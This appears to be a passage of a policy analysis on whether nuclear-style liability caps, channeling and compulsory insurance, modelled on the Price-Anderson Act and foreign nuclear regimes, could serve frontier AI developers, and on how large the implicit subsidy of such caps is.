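# Nuclear-style liability caps and channeling as a model for frontier AI

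## What is a nuclear-style liability regime, and why is it proposed for AI?

A nuclear-style liability regime is a set of legal rules for compensating victims of rare, very large accidents. One company is liable for the harm whether or not it was careless, and it must carry insurance. The law limits the total that victims can recover, and other companies in the same industry pay part of the compensation. The United States has had such a regime for nuclear power since 1957 under the Price-Anderson Act, and other countries have variants under two international conventions. Since 2024, several researchers and insurers have proposed a version for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

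### Companies that cannot pay

The regime addresses a gap in ordinary accident law. Liability for damages compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful, but only to the extent that companies can pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages that a court might order. For example, a company worth $10 billion might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. A safety measure that removed the whole danger for $50 million a year would therefore cost the company more than it saved. If the accident happened, victims would recover about 10% of their losses.

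Even a very valuable frontier developer might be unable to pay for a disaster caused by its model. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites press reports that value Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at close to $2 trillion. A company of that size could pay for a great deal of damage, but its valuation depends on expected profits and would probably collapse in the same week as the disaster. Anthropic would still owe a reported $518 billion for computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. The damage could also exceed any company's assets. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown.

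The opinion piece's harder objection is that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for an existential one. This is correct, and it limits what any liability scheme can cover. Trout (2024) accepts this limit in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. His proposal covers losses that are catastrophic but still insurable, and he leaves the uninsurable ones to a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024).

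Trout also argues that insurance should be compulsory even for rich developers. The developers who race ahead are likely to be the ones who most underestimate the danger, a form of what economists call the winner's curse. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that does not expect to cause harm. With compulsory insurance, the company has to pay a premium every year regardless, and its own optimism about the risk does not determine the amount.

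Nuclear power, like frontier AI, was a new technology with a small chance of a very large loss, developed by companies too small to pay for the worst case. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares several industries and finds nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, though it acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a meltdown.

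### One accident, from victim to payer

Suppose a reactor in farming country releases radioactive material after a relief valve sticks. A supplier machined the valve badly, and the operating company's inspectors missed the defect, though they might have caught it. The damage comes to $20 billion, and a dairy farmer downwind loses the herd and the use of the land.

Under negligence law, the farmer would have to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care, which would involve arguing with experts about metal fatigue and inspection logs. Under strict liability, the farmer has to show only that the accident caused the loss. American courts already apply strict liability to dynamite blasting, because flying debris remains a danger however careful the crew is. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) uses the blasting example to argue for strict liability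 for advanced AI. It would let victims pursue both the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it, whereas nuclear law channels liability to a single party.

A nuclear-style regime can channel liability to the operating company in two ways. Under legal channeling, the farmer can hold only the operating company liable, so a suit against the valve maker fails even if the valve was defective. Under economic channeling, the farmer can also sue the valve maker and win, but the operating company's insurance covers the judgment. Either way, the farmer is paid from the same source and the valve maker keeps its money, though under economic channeling a court may still find it liable. Both methods are meant to conserve insurance capacity. Without channeling, every supplier, builder and designer would need its own policy against the same accident, and an insurer that had sold policies to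 six of them could have to pay out on all six. Trout makes this argument for AI, saying that exclusive liability reduces insurers' total potential losses, so they can commit more to the single policy held by the liable company.

The operating company's insurer pays valid claims, including the farmer's, until the policy runs out. Every reactor owner in the country then owes a retrospective premium, a payment due only after an accident at one of their reactors. Once those premiums are spent, claims reach the liability cap, the legal limit on the total that victims can recover for one accident. If valid claims totaled $20 billion, the cap were $16 billion, and a court divided the money in proportion to each claim, the farmer would receive 80 cents on the dollar.

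A government backstop, a public commitment to pay losses above what insurance and the industry cover, would cover the remaining $4 billion. The government could provide it through an indemnity, a promise to pay damages that another party owes. Without a backstop, the farmer bears the last 20 cents.

After an accident, the operating company loses its plant and, like other reactor owners, owes a retrospective premium. Insurers, the other owners and perhaps taxpayers pay the rest. The company therefore has less reason to spend on safer equipment, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so a cap set well above the company's own worth, with compulsory insurance to match, makes more money available to victims than an unlimited claim on an insolvent company would. This is a good answer on compensation, but the argument addresses safety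 only if insurers charge careless companies more or make them change their practices, because the extra money isn't the company's own.

### How Congress built the regime

Congress built the nuclear liability regime in stages. In 1957 private insurers would sell a reactor owner about $60 million of cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives a range of $50 million to $65 million. The Price-Anderson Act required owners to buy this cover and added a federal indemnity of up to $500 million. (Whether the industry would have gone ahead without this help is still disputed.) A 1965 amendment reduced the federal indemnity by one dollar for every dollar of required cover above $60 million, which kept the total at $560 million.

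The 1957 Act did not itself spare victims from proving fault, although Tran describes strict liability as part of the original law. In 1966, Congress created something close to strict liability for serious accidents by allowing the regulator to write waivers into owners' insurance policies and indemnity agreements. The waivers apply after what the Act calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, roughly a severe release of radiation. The owner and its insurers then cannot argue that they were not at fault or that the claimant was careless, and they cannot claim charitable or governmental immunity. They also cannot argue that a suit is too late if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. After smaller accidents, victims depend on ordinary law, which may or may not treat running a reactor as an abnormally dangerous activity.

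In 1975 Congress introduced the retrospective premium. Each reactor of 100 megawatts or more would owe between $2 million and $5 million after an accident at any of them. These premiums counted as required cover, so every new reactor increased the industry's share and reduced the government's. Congress also limited the federal indemnity to licensees with required cover of less than $560 million, so the indemnity for large reactors would eventually fall to zero without being repealed. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) dates the end of the $560 million limit to 1982.

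In its 1988 amendments, Congress enlarged the pool by raising the maximum premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, payable at no more than $10 million a year, and tied the maximum to inflation. It also created a single federal claim, the public liability action, which displaced suits under state law and sent every case from one accident to one federal district court. Congress also removed a twenty-year limit on the waiver for late claims, which mattered because radiation can cause disease decades after exposure.

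In 2005 Congress raised the maximum premium written into the Act from $63 million to $95.8 million, but inflation adjustments had already brought owners' maximum to that figure. *Nuclear Regulation*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, had recorded the adjusted figure before the law changed. The yearly instalment did rise, from $10 million to $15 million. The 2005 law also extended the authority to cover new reactors to the end of 2025. In March 2024 Congress extended it again, to December 31, 2065, the longest renewal the Act has had. Reactors already under the regime would have kept their cover for as long as they ran, even without these extensions.

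### What each layer pays today

The current figures come from the July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happens | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | About $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all |
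| Surcharge of up to 5 percent | The same owners, if claims exceed the two amounts above | About $7.9 million per reactor, about $750 million in all |
| Anything further | For Congress to decide | No fixed amount |

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds these up to $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with the surcharge. Secondary accounts still quote a pool of about $13 billion, which fits an older count. The Congressional Research Service (2018) calculated $12.8 billion from 102 reactors at $121.3 million each, plus $450 million of primary insurance. Seven reactors have since left the pool, but inflation adjustments have raised each remaining reactor's share by 30 percent, and primary insurance rose to $500 million in January 2024. The cap therefore grows with inflation and falls whenever a reactor leaves the pool.

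American Nuclear Insurers, the insurance pool that writes the primary policies, sets the $500 million as a lifetime total for the site, so claims from one accident reduce what is left for the next. Owners would start paying the $15 billion only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, or about $2.3 billion a year across the industry, so the full amount would take more than six years to arrive. Congress foresaw this delay and allowed the NRC to request an advance of public money, to be repaid with interest from later premiums. The NRC may also pay the premium for an owner who cannot, and take a lien on the plant to recover the money.

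If claims look likely to exceed the cap, insurers and owners need a court's approval to pay out more than 15 percent of the limit. Further payments normally follow a plan that ranks the claims and reserves money for illnesses that have not yet appeared. In the $20 billion accident, the dairy farmer and all the other claimants would share $16.3 billion, leaving $3.7 billion of losses uncompensated.

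### Who pays above the cap

Papers on AI often say the government pays that remainder. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the Price-Anderson Act as having provided "a government backstop for excess losses", and Tran describes the federal government as the final guarantor. This is wrong as a description of current law for large commercial reactors. It is partly right about the original 1957 law, which provided a federal guarantee above private insurance, but only up to $500 million.

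Under 42 U.S.C. § 2210(c), the NRC must indemnify a power-reactor licensee only if the NRC requires that licensee to hold less than $560 million of cover. A large reactor's required cover, including retrospective premiums, is more than $15 billion, so the indemnity does not apply. Subsection (e) then caps total liability for an accident at such a reactor at the required cover plus the surcharge. The owner owes nothing above that cap, so there is no remaining debt for the government to take over.

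For claims above the cap, Congress instead offers a procedure. It "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" for full and prompt compensation. Within 90 days of a court's finding that claims may exceed the cap, the President must send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of funding, and at least one compensation plan. The Senate then has sixty days of continuous session to approve a plan, with debate limited to ten hours. The law does not specify an amount or a source of funds. It expressly allows Congress to raise the money through a levy on reactor owners, so the industry could ultimately have to pay. The Congressional Research Service is imprecise on this point. It writes in one place that the NRC indemnifies reactor owners above the limit, but later explains that any such payment would need congressional approval.

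Federal money does back some other nuclear activities. For a reactor under 100 megawatts, private cover may be as low as $4.5 million, and the government pays the rest of any damage up to $560 million. The NRC indemnifies nonprofit educational institutions for damage above the first $250,000 from accidents at their reactors. Contractors who run Department of Energy facilities have the largest guarantee, $16.6 billion per accident since 2023, all of which ultimately comes from public money.

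An AI bill based on the 1957 Act would put a stated sum of taxpayers' money behind AI developers. If the bill instead followed the law as it now applies to large reactors, victims of the very worst accidents would have to wait for Congress to vote on further compensation.

### The conventions abroad and the proposals for AI

Outside the United States, the main models are the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, a United Nations treaty. Both use legal channeling, which means victims can claim only from the reactor's operator. American law lets victims sue others, but the operator's insurance pays. Germany and Austria contested legal channeling while governments were drafting the Paris Convention, because it would let a negligent supplier escape liability. According to Tran, the Paris rules require at least €700 million from the operator's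 insurance, €500 million from the state where the reactor stands and €300 million from the member states together. The total of €1.5 billion is about a tenth of the American one, but Paris members commit public money before any accident, which Congress no longer does for large reactors. The Vienna Convention lets each state choose its own limit.

For AI, Trout has proposed that developers bear exclusive but capped liability, with compulsory insurance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for AI companies to be required to buy nuclear-style insurance. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the developers, along with special liability rules and government backstops. These proposals are meant to have money ready for victims and put a price on the danger before a catastrophe occurs.

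## Did liability caps make nuclear power possible?

The record suggests that American reactor makers wanted protection from lawsuits that they could not insure against, but Congress could have given it to them without limiting what victims recover. Supporters of the nuclear regime often make a broader claim, that private companies would not have built reactors if Congress had not limited what they could owe. If the record supported that claim, a country that wants a risky new industry might have to accept a cap to get one.

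### What the companies told Congress

In 1954 Congress was ending the government's monopoly on reactors. Nobody had needed liability insurance while the government owned every reactor and bore its own losses. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that one accident could cost more than the assets of any contractor or insurer. He asked for government cover above whatever private insurers would sell. The 1954 law left this out because no private reactor would run for years. It did protect one supplier, the government, which leased fuel to reactor owners. The owners had to hold the government harmless for any damage the fuel caused.

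Industry warnings became blunter. A Westinghouse vice president testified that his company would not build even a test reactor without liability protection, according to Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of the Price-Anderson Act. At a closed seminar that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held in March 1956, reactor makers and utilities asked for complete indemnity, and several utilities said they would not start construction without protection. Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison, said his company would build its reactor but would not load the fuel without protection.

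A year earlier Searing had told the same committee that the lack of insurance would not hold up his project, because Consolidated Edison was large and the danger was still three or four years away. In 1955 Westinghouse had also seemed willing to wait while insurers studied the problem. Companies that stand to gain from a law have an incentive to say they need it, and Representative Chet Holifield remarked that the champions of private atomic power were "suddenly becoming a little coy".

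The companies' actions are better evidence. The first Price-Anderson bill failed in July 1956. Yet by October, three large private projects held federal construction permits: Consolidated Edison's, Commonwealth Edison's, and one led by Detroit Edison. The Joint Committee took up the subject again in three days of hearings in March 1957 (*Governmental Indemnity and Reactor Safety*, 1957), and President Eisenhower signed the Act that September. The permits show that companies were prepared to commit to projects before they had liability protection. But the companies probably expected some such law, because both parties favored it, so the permits don't prove that anyone would have run a reactor without protection.

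Insurers were willing to cover reactors, but for much less than the estimated damage from a severe accident. In the spring of 1956 they formed three pools. Two pools of shareholder-owned insurers together offered about $50 million per installation, and a pool of mutual insurers hoped to add $11 million to $15 million. The total of about $60 million was four times the most that insurers had ever made available to another American industry. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that a full release of radioactive material from a 200-megawatt plant could cause between $180 million and $900 million of property damage. At the upper figure, private insurance would have covered about 7 percent of the damage.

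### Why suppliers had more to fear

A utility could put a reactor in a separate company, as Detroit Edison and its partners did when they formed the Power Reactor Development Company to build, own and run theirs. If an accident bankrupted that company, its backers might lose only what they had invested. A manufacturer like General Electric could not easily protect itself this way. If the reactor's owner was insolvent, victims would look for a solvent company that had contributed to the accident, and a manufacturer with factories in many other industries would be the obvious target.

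Suppliers also had a worse bargain than utilities. A supplier profited once, when it sold the equipment, but could be sued over a defect decades later, after someone else had maintained the equipment for years. The utility controlled that maintenance, earned money from the plant every year, and could ask its regulator to let it recover the cost of insurance from customers. A small firm that sold a valve for a few thousand dollars might lose everything it owned in a lawsuit.

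Congress therefore extended the protection to designers, builders and parts suppliers as well as owners. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader later objected that this also sheltered General Electric and Westinghouse, which could have paid substantial damages. They were wealthy, as he said, but their wealth was also why they had so much to lose from a single sale. Protecting only poor suppliers would not have answered the objection they had brought to Congress.

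### What the cap itself contributed

In 1956 Congress could have chosen a version of the law with no cap. The AEC proposed that the government indemnify owners, operators, manufacturers, designers and builders for every claim above the available private insurance. Its staff thought any ceiling would be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation. They also worried that limiting liability might be unconstitutional. The bill would have given the companies the complete indemnity they had asked for at the seminar.

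Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, did not think Congress would pass "a blank check" in the form of an unlimited indemnity. The Joint Committee's staff director, James Ramey, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion, and Anderson accepted the figure. The ceiling began as a way to reassure legislators who worried about the budget. Once the indemnity had a ceiling, the companies needed a cap on their own liability, or they would have owed whatever the government did not pay. An unlimited indemnity would have protected them equally well, but taxpayers would have borne the losses that the cap left with victims.

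The cap matters more to reactor owners today because the federal indemnity for large reactors has lapsed, leaving only the cap to protect them from claims that exceed the industry's pool. In the 1950s, the government offered up to $500 million in indemnity, so companies' decisions to build then are weak evidence of whether a cap without public money behind it would have been enough.

State ownership was another way to get reactors built, and Britain used it to open the Calder Hall nuclear power station in 1956. In the United States, Holifield and Senator Albert Gore sponsored a bill directing the AEC to build and operate several types of power reactor itself. It passed the Senate, but the House sent it back to committee by 203 votes to 191. If seven members had voted the other way, the House would have kept the bill under consideration, and private liability would hardly have mattered in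 the program it proposed. After the vote, Democratic leaders declined to call up the Price-Anderson bill before the session ended.

Utilities also had reason to hesitate because nobody knew whether the plants would make money. In the second round of its demonstration program, the AEC offered to contract directly for the reactor, leaving the utility to supply the site and the conventional generating equipment. Even on those terms, only two of the original proposals went ahead. Unlike the liability cap, the AEC's direct spending on reactors addressed doubts about profitability.

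When the Supreme Court upheld the Act in the 1978 *Duke Power* case, it accepted a finding that the plants at issue would not be built without the Act. That finding concerned the Act as a whole, so it does not show that the liability cap itself made the plants possible.

### Countries that built without a cap

Japan, Germany and Switzerland all hold reactor operators liable without limit. Critics of Price-Anderson cite them as proof that nuclear power doesn't need a cap, though the dates weaken that argument.

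| Country | Unlimited liability began | Power reactors ordered before | Power reactors ordered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1962, under a 1961 law | Two: Tokai and a small demonstration plant | More than 50 |
| Switzerland | 1984 | All five commercial reactors | None |
| West Germany | 1985 | All of them | None |

West Germany and Switzerland removed their caps on operators' liability only after all their reactors had been ordered. Construction of the last three West German plants began in 1982, and the last Swiss plant, Leibstadt, was nearly complete when the law removing the Swiss cap took effect. The two countries' experience shows that operators will keep running finished plants under unlimited liability, but not that anyone will order a new one. The lack of later orders is not evidence that new plants required a cap either, because public opposition was already strong and the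 Chernobyl accident followed in 1986.

Japan is the strongest counterexample to the claim that no private company will build without a cap. Private utilities there ordered more than 50 reactors under a law that set no limit on their liability. But the utilities had other help. They were regional monopolies, and regulated prices let them recover their costs from customers. The 1961 law required them to carry only a fixed amount of financial security, and it provided for government aid, subject to parliament's approval, if damages exceeded that amount. Bankruptcy would also have limited what any utility actually paid.

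The Japanese law also made the operator the only party that victims could sue. General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors to Japan, and Hitachi and Toshiba built them, without fear of claims from the public. Switzerland and West Germany shielded suppliers as well. Japan's experience suggests that a private industry can grow without a cap when the law protects suppliers and the state is likely to help. It does not show what would have happened if suppliers had also been liable.

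### India's experiment with supplier liability

India came closer to testing that. Its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 took effect in November 2011. The act capped the liability of the operator, the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India, at 15 billion rupees (about $160 million at recent exchange rates). The government would pay further damages up to an international limit of 300 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account.

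Most countries let an operator recover money from a supplier only if the contract between them says so or if someone caused the damage on purpose. India also let the operator recover if defective equipment or substandard services had caused the accident. Many Indians remembered the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, for which the company settled for $470 million, and they did not want to excuse another foreign manufacturer.

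General Electric and Westinghouse, the two American companies India had hoped to attract, held back, as did the French supplier Areva. None of the three began building a reactor in India while the law was in force. The amount at stake was modest for companies of that size, because an operator could not recover more from a supplier than it had paid to victims. They may have worried more about the uncertainty created by another section of the Act, which preserved proceedings under other laws. Suppliers feared that victims might use it to sue them directly for sums that the operator's cap did not limit.

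This is fairly good evidence that suppliers care about channeling, but it doesn't show whether operators need a cap, because the operator had one throughout. The operator was also a state company that didn't have to persuade private investors to accept the risk of an accident.

India is not a clean test even of supplier liability, because other factors could also have held back new plants. Indian law allowed only state-controlled companies to run nuclear plants, which tied new construction to public budgets. The Fukushima accident in March 2011, before the liability law took effect, strengthened local opposition to new plants. Farmers and fishing communities resisted the French project at Jaitapur, and protests in Gujarat helped push Westinghouse's project to another state. The French and Indian sides could not agree on a price for Jaitapur's electricity. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy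 in 2017 after heavy losses on American reactors, and Areva had to sell its reactor business to the French utility EDF.

Two other facts suggest that liability was not the only obstacle. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, began work on more reactors at Kudankulam in 2017 under the same law, although a state-backed supplier can take risks that a private one cannot. In 2015, Indian insurers set up a pool of 15 billion rupees, partly to cover suppliers against the operator's claims, but the American and French projects still did not start.

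In December 2025 India repealed the 2010 law through the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, or SHANTI Act. Under the new law, operators can recover from suppliers for defective equipment only if the contract provides for it. The law still caps the operator's liability, but the cap varies with the size of the reactor. It also lets private companies own and run plants. If foreign suppliers now sign contracts, supplier protection and the arrival of private customers will both be plausible reasons.

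### Whether AI needs the same help

Frontier developers are investing heavily without a liability cap, which reactor makers said they would hesitate to do. Anthropic has reportedly taken on hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments, though no law caps what it would owe for a catastrophe. Insurance doesn't explain investors' confidence either. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, which is small compared with the claims it already faces in court. A large enough judgment might change investors' minds, but developers have so far raised and spent record amounts without a cap or adequate insurance, so it is hard to argue that they need a cap to exist.

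An argument that AI needs help to grow therefore has to be about the businesses that use it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes such an argument in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, sponsored the paper, and one of the paper's four recommendations is to license independent verifiers.

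CSIS observes that many businesses cannot do work they cannot insure, because customers refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. Its main example is from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply. CSIS fears a milder version of this for AI, now that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

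Businesses that use AI cannot easily pass the risk back to its developers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. The exception for intellectual property claims would not help a hospital sued over an injured patient. Insurers worry that a fault in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of policyholders at once, so they could not rely on spreading independent risks. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for such losses, above a layer of private insurance and a second layer funded by the industry. CSIS would phase in the backstop after a national database of AI incidents has begun to show how often losses occur and how large they are.

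Private insurers offered commercial reactors a record amount of coverage, and the dispute was about damage above that amount. CSIS incorrectly writes that insurers had made clear they would not cover reactors at any price utilities could pay. It also describes the federal government as standing behind both private layers of the nuclear regime, which is no longer the law for large reactors.

The larger weakness is that the harm to adoption is still a forecast. An approved exclusion lets an insurer withdraw cover, but AIG, one of the companies that sought approval, has said it has no current plans to use it. Many existing policies don't mention AI, and businesses generally assume they cover it. CSIS also cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, in which more than 90 percent wanted cover designed for AI and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for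 it. This shows demand for insurance, but buyers who want cover will often go ahead without it.

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. As CSIS acknowledges, they point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. Several insurers began selling specialist AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without federal help, though in small amounts. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature and that AI cannot wait that long. But during those twenty years, businesses moved their sales, records and payments online while cyber insurance was scarce and standard policies were excluding the risk. This suggests that a useful technology can spread widely before its insurance market matures.

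CSIS also compares the United States with China, where four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other priority technologies. Chinese technology insurance premiums reportedly grew about 44 percent in 2025, compared with roughly 7.4 percent for the whole insurance industry. Those figures measure insurance sales across many technologies before the guidelines appeared, so they don't show that any Chinese firm adopted AI because it could buy insurance.

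If CSIS is right about adoption, a cap on developers' liability would still be an odd remedy. A hospital that uses an AI system to read scans needs cover for its own mistakes and for the system's. Limiting what a patient can recover from the developer would not reduce the hospital's liability, and might give patients more reason to sue the hospital. Channeling would help if the law made the developer the only party that victims could sue, but a regime reserved for catastrophes would not apply to one misread scan. A federal backstop could encourage insurers to cover the hospital against a failure that hit thousands of users at once, and Congress could provide one without capping anyone's liability. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the federal government shares insurers' largest terrorism losses without setting a general limit on what victims can recover from insured businesses.

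## How large a subsidy is a liability cap?

A liability cap saves a company money even if the company would have operated without one. Economists call the saving an implicit subsidy because the company avoids a cost that its business creates, although the government spends nothing. The saving is often much smaller than the damage above the cap because, even without a cap, a company can't pay more than it has.

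### What a cap is worth to a company

Let p be the probability of an accident in any one year, L the loss it would cause, C the cap, and A the assets that the company could lose. Without a cap, the company would pay either the whole loss or everything it had, whichever was smaller, which is written min(L, A). With the cap it pays only C. In an average year the cap therefore saves the company:

p × (min(L, A) − C)

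This holds as long as C is smaller than both L and A. A company with fewer assets than the cap gains nothing from it, because the company would go bankrupt before paying that much. If the loss exceeds the company's assets, a further p × (L − A) of expected harm falls on other people with or without a cap.

A hypothetical AI developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The developer could pay at most $500 billion in damages, and the law caps its liability at $50 billion. Under the cap, it bears $50 million of the expected harm each year and is relieved of $450 million. The remaining $500 million is beyond what it could pay, so victims or taxpayers would still bear half of the expected harm if the cap were repealed.

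Horst (2006), in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, measures the subsidy against the company's value in this way. He argues that most earlier authors ignored bankruptcy and in effect multiplied p by the whole loss above the cap. For the invented developer that would give $950 million a year, more than twice the real saving. Horst also finds a ceiling on the subsidy. A company that would rather close than face its full liability loses only its profits by closing. If the developer expected to earn $300 million a year with the cap in place, the cap could not be worth more than $300 million to it, however large the possible disaster. (His model also counts what a capped company saves by spending less on safety.)

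The $950 million figure would be reasonable if the alternative to the cap were a law requiring insurance for the entire loss. The economist Anthony Heyes makes that comparison in the policy magazine Regulation (2002). He was answering Benjamin Zycher's claim that reactor owners would receive an actual subsidy only if an accident exceeded the cap, which had never happened. Heyes replied that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

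Heyes is right that the benefit comes every year, but its size depends on what the law would otherwise require. Full insurance would cost more than the expected loss. To be sure of paying the $950 billion above the developer's cap, insurers would need investors to put that much money at risk. If those investors wanted an extra 3 percent a year, the cover would cost $28.5 billion a year, thirty times the expected payout.

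### The estimates for reactors

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy from the premium for the first $160 million of cover, which reflects what insurers expected to pay on that layer, and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They fitted a single curve to both figures, relating the size of an accident to its probability. The curve was log-logistic, which allows for rare losses far larger than the typical one. They then calculated the average loss above the cap as $60 million per reactor per year under the old $560 million limit, and $22 million after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

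Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment published under the same title, pointed out that the insurer pays the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large. Dubin and Rothwell had treated the policy as covering only accidents with total damage of up to $160 million. The same premium therefore covers more accidents than they had assumed, which implies that each is less likely. Their mistake had inflated the estimated subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The corrected figures, which Heyes and Liston-Heyes repeat in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), are $13.3 million per reactor per year before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

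The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes costs for Congress, estimated the subsidy from engineering studies instead of insurance premiums. CBO's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) took accident probabilities from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and damage from a Department of Energy model of a release at Limerick, near Philadelphia. It counted $5 million for each death and $2.5 million for each injury, and put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year.

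| Estimate | Liability limit | Subsidy per reactor per year | Per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million | 0.76 cents |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | $22 million | 0.28 cents |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million | 0.17 cents |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | $2.3 million | 0.03 cents |
| Congressional Budget Office | About $10 billion | $0.6 million | 0.01 cents |

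The last column assumes a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time and produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The subsidy is less than a cent per kilowatt-hour on any of these estimates. The CBO adds that even if its figure were ten times too low, paying a fair premium would raise the lifetime cost of electricity from a new plant by only about 1 percent.

### Why the estimates disagree

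The estimates differ partly because they use different caps, and a higher cap leaves less damage uncovered. But even the estimates for the $7 billion limit differ by a factor of about ten, and the CBO's estimate is lower still.

Accident frequency explains some of this, because insurers and engineers disagreed about it. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, reported an average premium of about $800,000 a year. Even if administration absorbed 60 percent of that, the premium implied a serious accident about once every 110 years at each reactor, at least thirty times the NRC's estimate. They concluded that nuclear insurance was very expensive to administer, or that insurers thought reactors much more dangerous than regulators did, or both. Subsidy estimates based on premiums will tend to be larger than those based on engineering studies.

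The assumed size of the worst accident matters even more. Heyes and Liston-Heyes also applied their method to the Darlington plant in Ontario, where Canadian law capped liability at C$75 million. They ran ten scenarios because experts disagreed about the worst case. Damage ranged from C$1 billion to C$100 billion, and the annual probability was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. The resulting subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million per reactor per year, a factor of about 300, and nearly all of that range came from the size of the accident. The corrected American estimate relied on a single scenario, an accident of $10 billion or more. Earth Track, a group critical of energy subsidies, points out that the Japanese government's estimate of the Fukushima cleanup is more than 15 times the largest sum the American system could pay.

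Surprisingly, making the worst accident ten times as likely raised the Canadian subsidy by only 6 to 27 percent in most scenarios, and at most doubled it. The American figures are similarly odd. The scenario gives accidents of $10 billion or more a probability of 8 in 10 million per reactor per year. To produce a $2.3 million subsidy at that rate, those accidents would have to leave an average of about $2 trillion or more uncovered. Accidents of $7 billion to $10 billion could account for the rest of the subsidy only if they happened more often than once every 2,000 reactor-years, or roughly every twenty years across the American industry.

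The fitting method may be the cause. Heyes and Liston-Heyes followed Dubin and Rothwell in computing two ratios, one for how well the curve matched the premium and one for how well it matched the worst-case probability. They then chose the curve that brought the product of the ratios close to one. But the product is also one if the curve is a thousand times too high on one measure and a thousand times too low on the other. If the premium and the worst-case probability are right, the published subsidies are probably too high.

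The CBO's figure of $600,000 a year also doesn't match the accident it describes. An accident causing about $500 billion in damage 3 times in every 100 million years would average $15,000 a year. A frequency of about 1.2 in a million years would give the published figure, and the NRC study the CBO cites does describe severe accidents that happen at most once in a million years. But the CBO doesn't show how it calculated the $600,000, and it warns against treating the result as a precise estimate.

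None of these estimates limits the loss to what the owner could pay. The CBO defines the subsidy as the difference in premium between full cover and $10 billion of cover. Suppose a utility worth $30 billion caused the CBO's hypothetical $500 billion accident. Full insurance would have to cover the $490 billion above the cap, but under ordinary liability the utility could pay only another $20 billion. Measured against ordinary liability, the subsidy would be about 4 percent of the CBO's figure.

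This is why Rothwell could help estimate the subsidy in 1990 and later seem to doubt that it existed. In *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (2002), he concluded that there had been "no direct subsidy" of the industry, according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. The government had not paid any victims on the industry's behalf, and the pool offered victims more than a bankrupt utility could. Both statements can be true even if the cap saves owners money every year.

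### Is the subsidy small?

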